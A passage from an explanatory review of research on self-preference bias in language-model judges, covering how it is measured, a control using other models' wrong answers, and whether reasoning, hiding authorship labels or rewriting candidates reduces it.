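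*Beyond the Surface* checked its panel against human annotators on 100 pairs of answers. The panel gave the stronger model a win rate of 66%, the annotators gave it 63%, and the two agreed on 74 pairs. But language models wrote both answers in every pair, so the check could not have revealed a preference for machine writing over human writing.

A test for shared preference needs a standard outside the models, such as human readers or an objective check, and candidates written by people. Chen and colleagues had answer keys, but all the competing answers came from language models, so their harmful rates don't measure whether a judge would reject a correct human answer.

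Even a perfect panel would leave a problem, because the DBG score nets two kinds of error against each other. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, write this kind of net score as unearned credit minus unrecognized merit:

net bias = (1 − a) × h − a × (1 − g)

Here a is the share of pairs in which the judge's text really is better, h is how often the judge picks its own text when it is worse, and g is how often it picks its own text when it is better. For Ash without a remedy, this gives 0.15 − 0.05, or 10 points. Remedies A and B both bring the result to −2 points, although one improves the judge and the other makes it worse.

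If a judge guesses, h and g are both one half, and the formula gives a net bias of 0.5 − a. A weak model that guesses, and whose own answers deserve to win 8% of the time, would have a net bias of 42 points without favoring anything.

Something like this probably explains the largest bias in *Beyond the Surface*. When the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B judged its own answers against Llama-3.1-70B's, its DBG score was 41.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the 14-billion-parameter version. The paper takes this as evidence that larger judges are less biased. But when Roytburg and colleagues repeated the comparison, the tiny model gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 49.8% and other models' inferior answers about 50%, which is about what guessing would give.

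### Swapping in another model's mistake

That second figure comes from the control that Roytburg and colleagues propose. A judge that has failed a question may be unable to recognize a correct answer from anyone, so it will often vote for a wrong one. If that wrong answer is its own, the vote is counted as self-preference.

The control starts with a question that the judge got wrong and a reference model got right. The researchers record the probability that the judge gives its own wrong answer. They then take out that answer, put in a wrong answer to the same question from a third model, and ask again with the reference answer unchanged:

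Δ = s(own wrong answer, reference answer) − s(third model's wrong answer, reference answer)

Here s is the probability that the judge votes for the first answer named, averaged over both orders of presentation. When several other models also failed the question, their scores are averaged before the subtraction. The mean of Δ over all such questions measures how much extra preference the judge gives its own wrong answers, and a one-sided paired t-test checks whether this mean is above zero. Where no answer key exists, an answer counts as wrong if a panel of models, or a single model, preferred the reference answer.

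The researchers applied this to four earlier experimental designs, including those of Chen and colleagues and *Beyond the Surface*. Altogether they tested 37,448 pairs from nine datasets, with judges ranging from GPT-3.5 to Llama 4. These rows show how differently it can turn out (the middle column of percentages is the first minus the surplus):

| Dataset | Judge | Probability for its own wrong answer | For another model's wrong answer | Surplus, in points |
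|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY (reading) | Llama 4 Scout | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 |
| QuALITY (reading) | Llama 3.1 8B | 33.5% | 41.1% | −7.6 |
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5 72B | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | GPT-4 | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

The two Llama judges looked almost equally biased before the control. After it, Llama 4 Scout shows a modest preference for its own mistakes, while Llama 3.1 8B prefers other models' mistakes. Each judge's surplus had the same sign against all four reference models, so neither result depends on one unusual model. A remedy for self-preference would therefore have nothing to correct in Llama 3.1 8B on this task.

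On average, the control accounts for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, leaving 10.4%. The 89.6% is the mean percentage drop over 50 combinations of judge and dataset, excluding the news summaries. A judge that favors other models' mistakes counts as a drop of more than 100%, as with Llama 3.2 3B on general knowledge, which counts as 167%. If such cases counted as exactly 100%, the remainder would be about 15%. The average also hides exceptions. Qwen2.5-72B keeps 37% of its measured bias in mathematics, and seven of the eleven judges still show a statistically significant surplus on general knowledge. Overall, about half of the original findings remain significant.

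The results on news summaries fit poorly with the self-recognition account. The summaries come from the two datasets that Panickssery and colleagues used to link recognition to preference. With the control, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favored other models' inferior summaries over their own by 18 to 23 points. This doesn't refute the link, because Roytburg and colleagues didn't measure recognition on these summaries and relied on GPT-5.2 to label which ones were inferior. Some of the substitutes also came from newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3, and may have been better.

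That last worry applies to the whole method, because two answers can both be wrong while one is much more persuasive. Roytburg and colleagues checked whether judges and their substitutes had similar overall win rates, and found a correlation of 0.85 between the two. Excluding substitutes from the judge's own family barely changed the results.

The researchers also tested whether the remaining bias came from agreement with the final answer. When the substitute gives a different wrong answer, the judge may prefer its own because it rates that answer as correct. So they repeated the test using only substitutes with the same final answer as the judge. Averaged over mathematics, general knowledge and code, Llama 3.3 70B still favored its own version by 13 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 12 and Qwen2.5-72B by 8. The other eight judges had no surplus. Agreement with the final answer can't explain the three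 surpluses, so the possible causes left are recognition, predictability, style, or agreement about the reasoning.

The control can't measure shared preference either. Machines wrote both the judge's answer and the substitute, so any extra credit the judge gives to machine text in general cancels out in the subtraction. A surplus of zero means that the judge has no special preference for its own mistakes, but it could still prefer machine-written text to human-written text by any margin.

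Measurements of self-preference in newer judges need the same caution. Chae and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 rated its own selections 0.86 points higher than others', but the 2026 judges' apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for confounds.

### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

Letting the judge reason before it gives a verdict is an easy remedy, and it shows why the control matters. Chen and colleagues first made each judge answer with a single letter, then let it write out its reasoning first. With reasoning, the harmful rate fell for all five judges on all three benchmarks. It fell from 57% to 19% for Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, and from 65% to 21% for Llama 3.1 8B on code. The effect was weaker on general knowledge, where the rate for Llama 3.3 70B fell only from 73% to 69%. This pattern is consistent with shared belief as a cause. A judge can discover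 its mistake by redoing a calculation or tracing a program, but reasoning from a false fact usually leads back to the same false answer.

Models trained to reason at length had even lower rates. That comparison is harder to interpret because each of these models judged its own answers, so the mistakes being judged changed along with the judge. The harmful rate can also fall when a judge declares more ties, since a tie doesn't count as a vote for the judge's own answer.

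Roytburg and colleagues tested the same five judges with their control. The table gives the surplus in points, first without reasoning and then with it:

| Judge | Mathematics | General knowledge | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.7 → −7.3 | 0.3 → −12.2 | 1.0 → 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.8 → 4.4 | 23.3 → 9.7 | 9.0 → 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.4 → 18.9 | 10.3 → −4.8 | 6.6 → 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −2.8 → 18.4 | 12.9 → 10.3 | 6.9 → 2.5 |
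| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.4 → 8.3 | 17.1 → 10.3 | 0.5 → 2.3 |

They conclude that the evidence for reasoning as a remedy is limited, and say that self-preference rose on general knowledge. The uncontrolled rates did rise there for four of the five judges, but the surplus, the measure their paper argues for, fell for all five. On mathematics the surplus rose for three judges, and on code most of the changes were small. A lower surplus isn't always an improvement. Llama 3.1 8B went from treating its own wrong answers on general knowledge like anyone else's to marking them down by 12 points.

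None of these changes is very reliable, because the runs with and without reasoning covered different numbers of questions. For Qwen2.5-14B in mathematics, where the surplus rose the most, there were 28 wrong answers without reasoning and 122 with it.

Other work doesn't settle whether reasoning reduces self-preference. In *Beyond the Surface*, three judges built on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had DBG scores of 2.6 points for the ordinary version, 4.8 for one reasoning version and 0.6 for another, QwQ-32B. QwQ-32B's score could not have been very large, because the panel already gave its answers a win rate of 92.4%. Of the three reasoning models Yang and colleagues tested, one favored its own answers and two disfavored them. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that reasoning made a judge more robust to every bias tested, including position and length, but it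 did not test self-preference.

Reasoning is probably still worth using where a judge can check the work, because reducing wrong verdicts is useful whatever caused them. But if the judge improves equally at rejecting its own mistakes and those of others, it has become more accurate without becoming less biased toward its own output. The experiments also don't test whether reasoning weakens the preference for machine-written prose in texts such as product descriptions, where the judge has no calculation to redo.

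### What a test should report

A test of any remedy should report at least the following:

- **Both rates, before and after.** How often does each judge pick its own text when it is better, and how often when it is worse? Readers also need the number of pairs behind each rate, the margin of error, the number of ties, and the names of the models.
- **The yardstick.** If people or an objective check decided which text was better, the result can cover shared preference, provided that people wrote some of the candidates. If a panel of models decided, it can't.
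- **A control with other models' text.** The judge should see equally wrong answers from other models, on the same questions, with and without the remedy. If its harmful rate falls from 40% to 30% while its rate for other models' mistakes falls from 35% to 25%, the surplus is 5 points both times and the remedy has not touched self-preference.
- **A check for guessing.** Yang and colleagues, who otherwise compare answers of equal quality, first require a judge to pick the clearly better answer in at least 80% of easy pairs.
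- **A check for damage.** If the remedy alters the candidates, someone with no stake in them should compare the old and new versions, as Mahbub and Feng did with human raters and with judges assessing other models' answers.

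## Does hiding who wrote a text help?

A judge can learn who wrote a candidate text from a label, such as "written by GPT-4", or from the text itself. Blind judging removes the label but doesn't change the text, so it should eliminate the label's effect and leave every other cause of favoritism in place. Disguising the text itself is a separate remedy with its own risks.

### Judging stories that nobody has written

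To isolate the effect of labels, Chae and colleagues used candidates that contained no model-written prose. Ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each made 30 selections of 20 story constraints from the same list of 200. A constraint is a ready-made sentence describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence.

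Every model picked from the same sentences, so wording could not reveal the author. The choice of sentences still did to some extent, as a simple classifier matched 51% of the selections to the right model, compared with 10% for guessing.

In the blind stage, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After adjusting for each judge's leniency and the quality of each model's selections, the researchers found an own-selection bonus of 0.181 points. It fell to 0.003 when they left out Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had each given one of two adjacent scores at least 81% of the time for each quality. Like a judge that guesses, a judge that scores everything alike can look biased, because it doesn't mark down its own weak selections and this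 appears as a bonus in the statistical model.

Dropping two judges after seeing their scores could have produced the result, so the researchers also kept all ten and let the bonus vary by judge. The average bonus was again 0.181 points, but its 95% interval ran from −0.08 to +0.44, and the standard deviation between judges was 0.41 points. They therefore detected no self-preference on average, although individual judges may still have favored or penalized their own selections.

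This stage also hid more than ordinary blind judging does, since the judges saw neither labels nor prose. It therefore doesn't show whether removing authors' names from essays or résumés would eliminate own-model preference.

### True and false labels

In the labeled stage, the prompt described each selection as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". For each judge, the researchers took 40 pairs, each with one of the judge's own selections and one by another model that it had scored almost equally when blind. The judge then scored every selection separately under both labels, so half of the labels were false. These are the average scores:

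| Who really made the selection | Label: the judge's own | Label: another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label alone shifted scores by about 0.4 points. The true author made almost no difference, but the researchers had ensured this by choosing pairs with nearly equal blind scores. False labels worked as well as true ones, which is more informative. If the judges recognized their own selections, that didn't stop a wrong label from influencing them.

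All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labeled as their own than to those labeled as another model's, by 0.19 to 0.65 points. Compared with their blind scores, six judges raised the "own" scores and lowered the "other" scores. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised the "own" scores, by 0.28 and 0.44 points, and GPT-5.5 only lowered the "other" scores, by 0.34. Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but lowered the "other" scores more.

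Removing only some of the labels can leave a model's bias unchanged. GPT-5.5's bias comes entirely from the label "another language model" on the rival texts, so deleting only "your own" would not reduce it.

The effect was smaller on real prose. Chae and colleagues had the models write 90 research proposals, which Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrote in a common style. Labeling a proposal as the judge's own raised its overall score by 0.20 points on a ten-point scale, about a third of the effect on story constraints after adjusting for the longer scale. The label also raised the scores for novelty and excitement but lowered the score for feasibility by 0.12.

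### Labels can also favor the other side

A "self" label doesn't always help the text that carries it. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, studied debates in which several copies of one model answer a question, read one another's answers and then revise their own. The prompt normally tells each copy which earlier answer was its own and which came from a peer. When the two answers differed, the researchers measured how often the copy switched to its peer's answer, minus how often it kept its own. Their model of this gap is

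gap = [(belief in peer's answer − belief in own answer) + (weight of "peer" label − weight of "self" label)] / total

The total is the sum of the copy's belief in every possible answer after the update. Removing the labels eliminates the second bracket and leaves the first. Between copies of one model, the first bracket should average zero because neither copy's answers are systematically better or more familiar. Removing the labels should therefore close the gap.

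Hiding the labels nearly closed the gap. For Qwen2.5-32B on a general-knowledge test, it was 0.608 with labels and 0.024 without them. The labels had made the model far too willing to adopt its peer's answer, and they also shifted models toward the peer in most of the other cases tested. This is the clearest evidence that hiding labels removes the label effect. In a debate between different models, though, the first bracket need not average zero, and anonymity would not change it.

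Naming the real model also lets its reputation affect the judgment. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 write blog posts on ten titles and then choose the best post for each. Without labels, each judge chose its own post 45% to 50% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. True labels raised Claude's figure from 47% to 60% but cut Gemini's from 45% to 11%. With false labels, Gemini chose its own posts 51% of the time when they were attributed to Claude, while Claude chose its own only 18% of the time when they were attributed to Gemini.

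Ten titles are too few to establish how much any one name affects a judge's choices, but the direction of Gemini's result shows that a model's name can count against its posts even when that model is the judge. A judge can also still favor its own posts when the names are hidden. Without labels, Gemini chose its own posts 45% of the time, while the other two judges chose Gemini's posts 7% to 12% of the time.

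### "Human", "AI" and "unknown"

Some labels give only the kind of author. Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, attached invented labels to pairs of human-written texts and then swapped them. With short stories, GPT-4o chose the first story 78% of the time when it was labelled human and the second machine-written, but 62% when the labels were swapped. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 83% and 61%. With answers to factual questions, swapping the labels shifted the two models' choices by only 4 and 6 percentage points.

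The paper ranks the labels, from best to worst, as expert, human, language model and "unknown source". The last place is doubtful, because "human" should gain more against the worst label than against "language model", but in three of the four comparisons it gained less against "unknown source". Gemini's preference for "human" stories, for example, was 22 points against "language model" and only 6 against "unknown source". "Unknown source" is also a label that may have its own effects, so a blind test should leave out the source line.

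Reading the judge's explanations won't reveal the problem. None of the explanations in that experiment mentioned the label. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, repeated the test with six judges and found that explanations mentioned the source label at most 2% of the time. Swapping the labels and counting how many verdicts change is a much better check.

### When hiding the label helps the machine

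If judges mark down text that carries an "AI" label, hiding the label will make them choose more machine-written text. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, measured this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one small incident in 99 styles. They took 30 of the retellings in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. People and 13 models then chose which version better matched the named style. In a second study, 14 models both wrote the machine versions and judged them. The table shows how often each group chose the machine's version:

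| Judges | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| 13 models, judging GPT-4's versions | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |
| 14 models, judging versions by all 14 | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% |

Hiding true labels raised the machine's share by 20 points in the first study and 15 in the second. Queneau's fame doesn't explain the label effect, because the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" produced a similar effect.

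The label affected the models' choices even when one text broke a rule that anyone can check. One exercise bans the letter "e". The translation of Queneau obeys the ban, while GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 runs with true labels, and in 23 of 36 when the label said a human had written it.

People are sometimes more suggestible than models. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that source cues biased people's judgments of logical fallacies more than those of language models. The difference may come from the task, since a label has more room to influence a judgment about how well a text matches a literary style than one about whether an argument contains a fallacy.

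Whether a higher machine share is a problem depends on how good the texts are. People who saw no labels chose GPT-4's versions about 55% of the time. If we take their choices as the standard, models that saw true labels fell 25 points short. Hiding the labels made the models choose more machine text, which brought them within 6 points of the standard.

With product descriptions, the same change could make the verdicts worse. Suppose again that the seller's kettle description is better by 0.3 points, but that Ash's gets a bonus of 0.6 for being predictable. If an "AI-written" label lowers Ash's score by 0.4, the net bonus is 0.2 and the seller wins by 0.1. Without the label, Ash wins by 0.3, because the label had been offsetting most of the bias toward predictable text.

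That doesn't make an "AI" label a good remedy. With a 0.4-point penalty, a machine-written description would also lose when it really was 0.3 points better and had no unfair advantage. The penalty also varies widely between judges, and a seller who uses a model could avoid it by not saying so. Blinding the judge and then correcting the remaining bias directly is safer than hoping the penalty will offset the bias.

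*Label Effects* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the two opposing effects in one experiment. Eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, rated how much they trusted answers to 150 health questions. Health professionals had written one set of answers and GPT-4o the other, and each answer appeared under both a "human" and an "AI" label. Every model gave higher ratings under the "human" label and, averaged over the two labels, rated GPT-4o's answers higher than the professionals'.

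Hiding the labels would remove the first effect but leave the second. Part of the second effect may be deserved, because 40 people without medical training also trusted GPT-4o's answers more, by 3.85 to 3.62 on a five-point scale. But those ratings measured trust rather than medical accuracy, so we can't infer from them how much of the effect is deserved.

### Telling the judge to ignore authorship

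A developer could instead leave the label in and tell the judge to ignore it. The nearest available tests suggest that how well this works depends on the bias. In experiments from *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, by Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash evaluated a job candidate or software connected with one of two rival models. The prompt also told each judge which model it was, sometimes falsely. The judges' ratings favored the option connected with their assigned identity 65.6% of the time, and 64.9% of the time when the prompt also told them to be "neutral and unbiased".

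A more specific warning can do better. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, gave judges pairs of answers in which the wrong one cited invented studies and institutions. A warning about this kind of false authority raised the share of correct verdicts from 79% to 91% for Claude Opus 4.6, and from 51% to 75% for Gemma 4 26B. Warning Claude before it judged also worked better than asking it to review its verdict afterwards. Of the 106 verdicts Claude first got wrong, the warning corrected 62 and the review corrected 28.

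The same approach failed for formatting. When Yin and colleagues warned three judges not to favor neatly laid-out wrong answers over plain correct ones, each judge's accuracy fell by less than one point. The judges had little room to improve, since all three were already right more than 90% of the time. Still, the result is no reason to expect a warning to remove a preference for machine-like style.

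None of these experiments told a judge to ignore a candidate's authorship label. Such an instruction could plausibly reduce the label effect, and perhaps also any bonus the judge gives to text it explicitly identifies as its own. It is unlikely to reduce a preference for predictable text, because the judge has no obvious way to work out how many points predictability added and subtract them. If the label is the only problem, deleting it is more reliable than asking the judge to ignore it. An instruction is more useful when authorship has to stay visible, for example because the judge must check a writer's credentials.

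### What blinding has to cover

Blind judging costs almost nothing and requires no access to the model's internals, so it makes sense to start there. It has to cover more than the line with the author's name:

- A candidate may name a model in its own text, as in a cover letter that praises ChatGPT. The job-candidate experiments suggest that this can affect a judge that has been told it is ChatGPT, so the judge's own prompt shouldn't name a model either.
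- A judge that reviews its draft in the same conversation can see that the draft came from its own turn. Moving the draft to a new conversation removes that clue.
- People who provide the standard of quality need blinding too. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, found that people chose human-written news summaries 45% of the time without labels, 61% with true labels and 24% with swapped ones. A remedy tested against labeled human choices would teach the judge their bias.

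Even completely hiding who wrote a text does not change the text itself, and the judges in Laurito and colleagues' product experiment favored the machine-written descriptions without seeing any names.

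## Does rewriting the candidates help?

If a judge that sees no names still favors machine-written text, the cause must lie in the text, so the obvious next step is to change the text. Researchers have done so in four ways:

- They change a few words in the judge's own answer and leave the rival's answer alone.
- They have the judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both answers sound like the judge.
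- They have another model rewrite every candidate in one style, which is style normalization.
- They have a model rewrite only the human's text.

What should happen to the judge's preference depends on the cause:

| What changes | Recognition | Predictability | Shared style | Shared belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few words in the judge's own answer | Weaker, if the judge goes by wording | Weaker | About the same | The same |
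| The rival's answer, now in the judge's words | Weaker, because both answers look like its own | Weaker | Weaker | The same |
| Every candidate, now in another model's style | Weaker | Weaker | Gone | The same |
| Only the human's text | The same, unless the judge takes the new text for its own | Weaker | Weaker | The same |

The last column is the same in every row because a faithful rewrite keeps a text's claims, so a judge that agreed with one candidate before the rewrite will still agree with it afterwards. None of the predictions in the table is for a stronger preference, but one of these operations did strengthen it.

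### Replacing two words

Mahbub and Feng (AAAI proceedings, March 2026) tested both the small edits and the judge's paraphrases. They used 2,086 questions from QuALITY, a reading test with four options per question and passages of about 4,200 words. Five models, from Qwen2.5-7B to DeepSeek-V3, each chose an option and wrote a short reason for it. The same models then judged pairs of answers with the passage in view. Mahbub and Feng kept only pairs with exactly one correct answer, showed each pair in both orders, and dropped any verdict that changed with the order.

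The larger judges overrated themselves. DeepSeek-V3 gave its own answers a win rate of 73% when they deserved 66%. It was a more accurate judge overall than Llama 4 Scout, but worse at rejecting its own wrong answers.

To link this to recognition, the researchers took the harmful cases, in which the judge's own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, and asked the judge in a separate conversation which of the two answers it had written. Across about 6,700 cases, claiming the wrong answer correlated with preferring it at 0.63. At that correlation, the two choices would match in about four cases out of five if judges claimed their own answer half the time and preferred it half the time.

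The association is strong, but it doesn't show that recognition causes the preference. A judge that believes option C is correct can pick the answer that chose C as the better one for that reason, and can also guess that it wrote that answer because C is what it would have said.

The synonym test is better evidence because the researchers changed something. Llama 3.3 70B, which was not one of the judges, picked two words in the judge's own reason and replaced them with synonyms. It avoided very common words and any word that appeared in the question. After the edits, all five judges rejected their own wrong answers more often, and so did four more that Mahbub and Feng added:

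| Judge | Rejects its own wrong answer | Recognizes its own answer | Change in overall accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 26.78% → 33.52% | 8.28% → 7.11% | −0.26 |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.84% → 32.18% | 66.99% → 65.89% | +2.34 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.28% → 31.43% | 76.23% → 72.94% | +2.33 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.56% → 63.94% | 46.17% → 42.84% | +0.05 |

These are modest gains. Kimi-K2 still chose its own wrong answer over a correct one 68% of the time, down from 71%.

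The edits might have worked by making the judge's answer worse. To test this, the researchers showed the same edited answers to judges that had written neither answer in the pair. Every judge reacted significantly more to an edit when the edited answer was its own. The researchers also hired 30 people to compare 500 answers before and after editing, with five people rating each pair, and found no difference in quality. Visible damage to the prose therefore can't explain much of the effect.

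The last column of the table is less encouraging. It also includes the pairs in which the judge's own answer was correct. Suppose Mistral Small's answer was correct in 200 of 300 pairs. The edits would have given it about seven more correct verdicts in the other 100 pairs, but its total fell slightly, so it must have lost seven or eight among the 200. This means it was marking down its own answers whether they were right or wrong.

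Overall accuracy rose for six of the nine judges, but it fell by 1.1 points for Llama 4 Maverick and by 2.8 for DeepSeek-V3, two of the strongest. A judge that is usually right loses more accuracy when it favors its own answers less. Llama 3.1 8B gained the most, 5.4 points, but that gain is hard to attribute to reduced self-preference, because Roytburg and colleagues, using their control on the same reading test, found that this judge preferred other models' wrong answers to its own.

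Mahbub and Feng also tried restyling computer programs. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B each judged pairs in which its own program was faulty and a rival model's program worked. Qwen3-Coder-480B changed the code's structure but kept its comments, and the researchers discarded the 2% of restyled programs whose output no longer matched the original's. When the rival was GPT-4o, Llama 3.3's accuracy rose from 39% to 50% after restyling, while Llama 3.1's stayed at 37%.

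The largest gain was in Llama 3.3's accuracy, which rose from 22.7% to 54.5% against GPT-3.5's programs. Those percentages match 5 and 12 programs out of 22, so they are imprecise. Its measured recognition on the same programs hardly changed, going from 13.6% to 14.3%.

### Recognition or familiarity?

Mahbub and Feng read the synonym result as support for recognition. They got the idea for the edits from research on detecting machine-written text. Detectors such as DetectGPT make small changes to a text and measure how much its perplexity changes for a given model. A large change suggests that that model wrote the text.

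This happens because a model mostly writes words to which it gives a high probability, so almost any substitute is less probable. Text by someone else already contains words the model would not have written, and replacing one of those barely lowers the text's probability. If the original word had a probability of 0.02 and the synonym has 0.05, the edit even makes the text more probable.

The four-token text from the definition of perplexity shows the size of the effect. Its tokens had probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which gave a perplexity of about 2.83. If a synonym with a probability of 0.05 replaces the second token and the other probabilities stay the same, the logarithms become −0.693, −2.996, −1.386 and −1.386. Their mean is −1.615, so the perplexity rises to exp(1.615), or about 5.03.

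The second model gave each of the four tokens a probability of 0.25, so its perplexity was 4. If it also gives the synonym a probability of 0.05, its perplexity rises to about 5.98. The same edit raises perplexity by 50% for this model and by 78% for the first model, which gave the original text a higher probability.

So the synonym result fits familiarity as well as it fits recognition. A judge that prefers predictable text would favor its own answer less after the edit, even if it didn't know who wrote it. The check with uninvolved judges can't separate the two explanations either, because judges reacted most to edits in their own text, which is also what we would expect from the perplexity figures.

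The recognition figures give some reason to doubt that the edits helped by making models less able to recognize their own answers. Kimi-K2's measured recognition fell by only about one point, while it rejected its own wrong answers 3.3 points more often. This comparison is rough, because the recognition figure covers all pairs and the accuracy figure covers only the harmful ones. Mistral Small's results are harder to explain by recognition. When choosing between two answers, it identified its own only 8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so it probably either named the rival's answer or changed its choice with the order. Yet it preferred its own wrong answers 73% of the time before the edits, and it gained the most from the edits.

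G. and Lindsey's results suggest that a judge may still register its own text internally without being able to report it. The familiarity explanation also has a problem, because two words are a small part of a longer answer. In a 50-token reason, two replacements like the one above would raise the judge's perplexity by only about 10%.

A better test would choose the synonyms by the probability the judge assigns them. An editor could replace two words in one copy of a text with synonyms just as probable as the originals, and the same words in another copy with improbable synonyms. If only the improbable synonyms reduced the preference, familiarity would be the better explanation. Researchers could run this test now on the Llama and Qwen judges, whose weights are openly available.

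### When the judge rewrites its rival's answer

When Mahbub and Feng had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer while keeping its meaning, judges identified their own answers more often than before and chose their own wrong answers more often too. Mahbub and Feng tried this because, if small edits help by blurring the difference in style, putting both answers in the judge's own wording should help more.

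Mahbub and Feng attribute this to shared belief. They argue that once the difference in style is gone, the judge can compare only the content, so it chooses the answer it agrees with. When the judge's own answer is wrong, it therefore usually chooses the wrong candidate.

Shared belief explains why some preference should remain, but it doesn't by itself explain why the preference should grow. If a judge's score is a sum of separate terms, removing the style term leaves the belief term where it was. For the preference to grow, the judge must give belief more weight once style stops telling the answers apart. That is possible, but the experiment leaves other explanations open:

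- The paraphrase may have weakened the rival's answer. The judge was rewriting an argument for an option it had rejected, and it may have done so badly. Mahbub and Feng describe their human and third-party checks for the synonym edits, not for the paraphrases.
- The rival's style may have been an advantage. If Llama 3.1 8B liked DeepSeek-V3's prose better than its own, putting DeepSeek's answer into Llama's prose would take away something that had been helping the correct answer.
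- The set of pairs changed. Verdicts that flip with the order don't count, and paraphrasing probably altered which verdicts flipped.

Showing the paraphrased pairs to uninvolved judges would test the first explanation. If those judges also moved toward the wrong answer, the paraphrase had damaged the right one.

The reversal counts against a simple version of the familiarity account, in which the judge scores more predictable prose higher. The paraphrase should have made the rival's answer much more predictable, but it might not have made it equally predictable, because a judge that expects option C will find an argument for option B less predictable in any wording. The judge's belief about the answer therefore affects its perplexity, and only measuring that perplexity before and after paraphrasing could show by how much.

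When both answers have the judge's style, the judge can only recognize its own by the content. The rise in recognition therefore means that the recognition question partly measures whether the judge agrees with an answer. This makes the correlation of 0.63 weaker evidence that judges favor text because they know they wrote it.

### Swapping the reasons

Mahbub and Feng swapped who wrote the reasons so that the judge's style and its belief favored different options. The judge wrote a reason for the rival's correct option, and the rival wrote one for the judge's wrong option. The judge then had to choose between the option it agreed with, explained in the rival's words, and the option it had rejected, explained in its own words.

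The three larger judges (Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3) moved toward the correct option when they had written the reason for it. The two smaller judges instead stuck to their wrong option more often when the rival had argued for it. Mahbub and Feng conclude that stronger models recognize their own writing and prefer it even when it contradicts their original choice.

A simpler explanation is that stronger models write better reasons. If everyone prefers DeepSeek-V3's arguments to Llama 3.1 8B's, both models will move toward the option DeepSeek argued for, as they did in the data. The test needed the same third-party check as the synonym edits. Without it, the swap shows that the reason matters as well as the option, but not why.

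Even so, shared belief limits how much rewriting can help. On an exam question, a rewrite that keeps the meaning has to keep the chosen option. Mahbub and Feng point out that eliminating self-preference would require the judge's decisions to be independent of its beliefs about what is correct. That would make it a worse judge, since it also uses those beliefs to spot other models' mistakes. Rewording the candidates can't correct a judge's mistaken belief, because it adds no new information.

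The limit is much less severe when the candidates make the same claims, as two descriptions of the same kettle do. The reversal on QuALITY is therefore a poor guide to how paraphrasing would affect product listings.

### Rewriting every candidate

Paraphrasing answers into the judge's own style is an odd way to make them neutral. *Beyond the Surface* used a different model, DeepSeek-V3, to rewrite both answers to each of 500 general requests, once in an "attractive" style and once in a humorous one. The researchers then measured self-preference with the DBG score, which is the win rate the judge gives its own answers minus the win rate a panel gives them. They removed DeepSeek-V3 from the panel because it had done the rewriting.

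| Judge | Style | DBG score before | DBG score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, without assistant training | Attractive | 18.7 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, without assistant training | Attractive | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Humorous | 8.4 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Humorous | 2.0 | 1.2 |

All four scores fell, but none reached zero. The paper suggests that style contributes to self-preference and that content probably accounts for some of the rest. That interpretation is reasonable and fits the prediction that rewriting should remove some causes but not shared belief. However, the drops could come from recognition, predictability or style, since DeepSeek's rewrite affects all three.

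The drops also vary in reliability. With 500 questions, the drop from 8.4 to 5.9 points is a net change of about a dozen verdicts, which could be chance, while the drop from 18.7 to 7.2 is a net change of nearly 60.

The larger drop has a different weakness, because a weak judge can get a high DBG score just by guessing. If Llama 3.1 8B was mostly guessing, it would choose its own answers about 50% of the time. Its score would then be about 20 if its original answers deserved to win 30% of the time against the 70B model's. DeepSeek-V3's rewriting might improve the weaker answers so that they deserved to win 42% of the time, and the score would fall to about 8 with no change in the judge.

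To check that rewriting had kept the meaning, the researchers plotted numerical representations of the 70B model's original and rewritten answers, and the two sets largely overlapped. Such a plot can show that the answers stayed on the same topics, but not whether a rewrite fixed an error or dropped a caveat.

Finally, with no human-written candidates and a panel of models, the experiment can't show whether normalization reduces shared preference.

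### Rewriting only the human's text

For shared preference, the closest evidence comes from experiments that rewrote human text and changed nothing else. The product experiment by Laurito and colleagues nearly fit this design, because the machine-written descriptions that the judges preferred were rewritten from the sellers' own listings.

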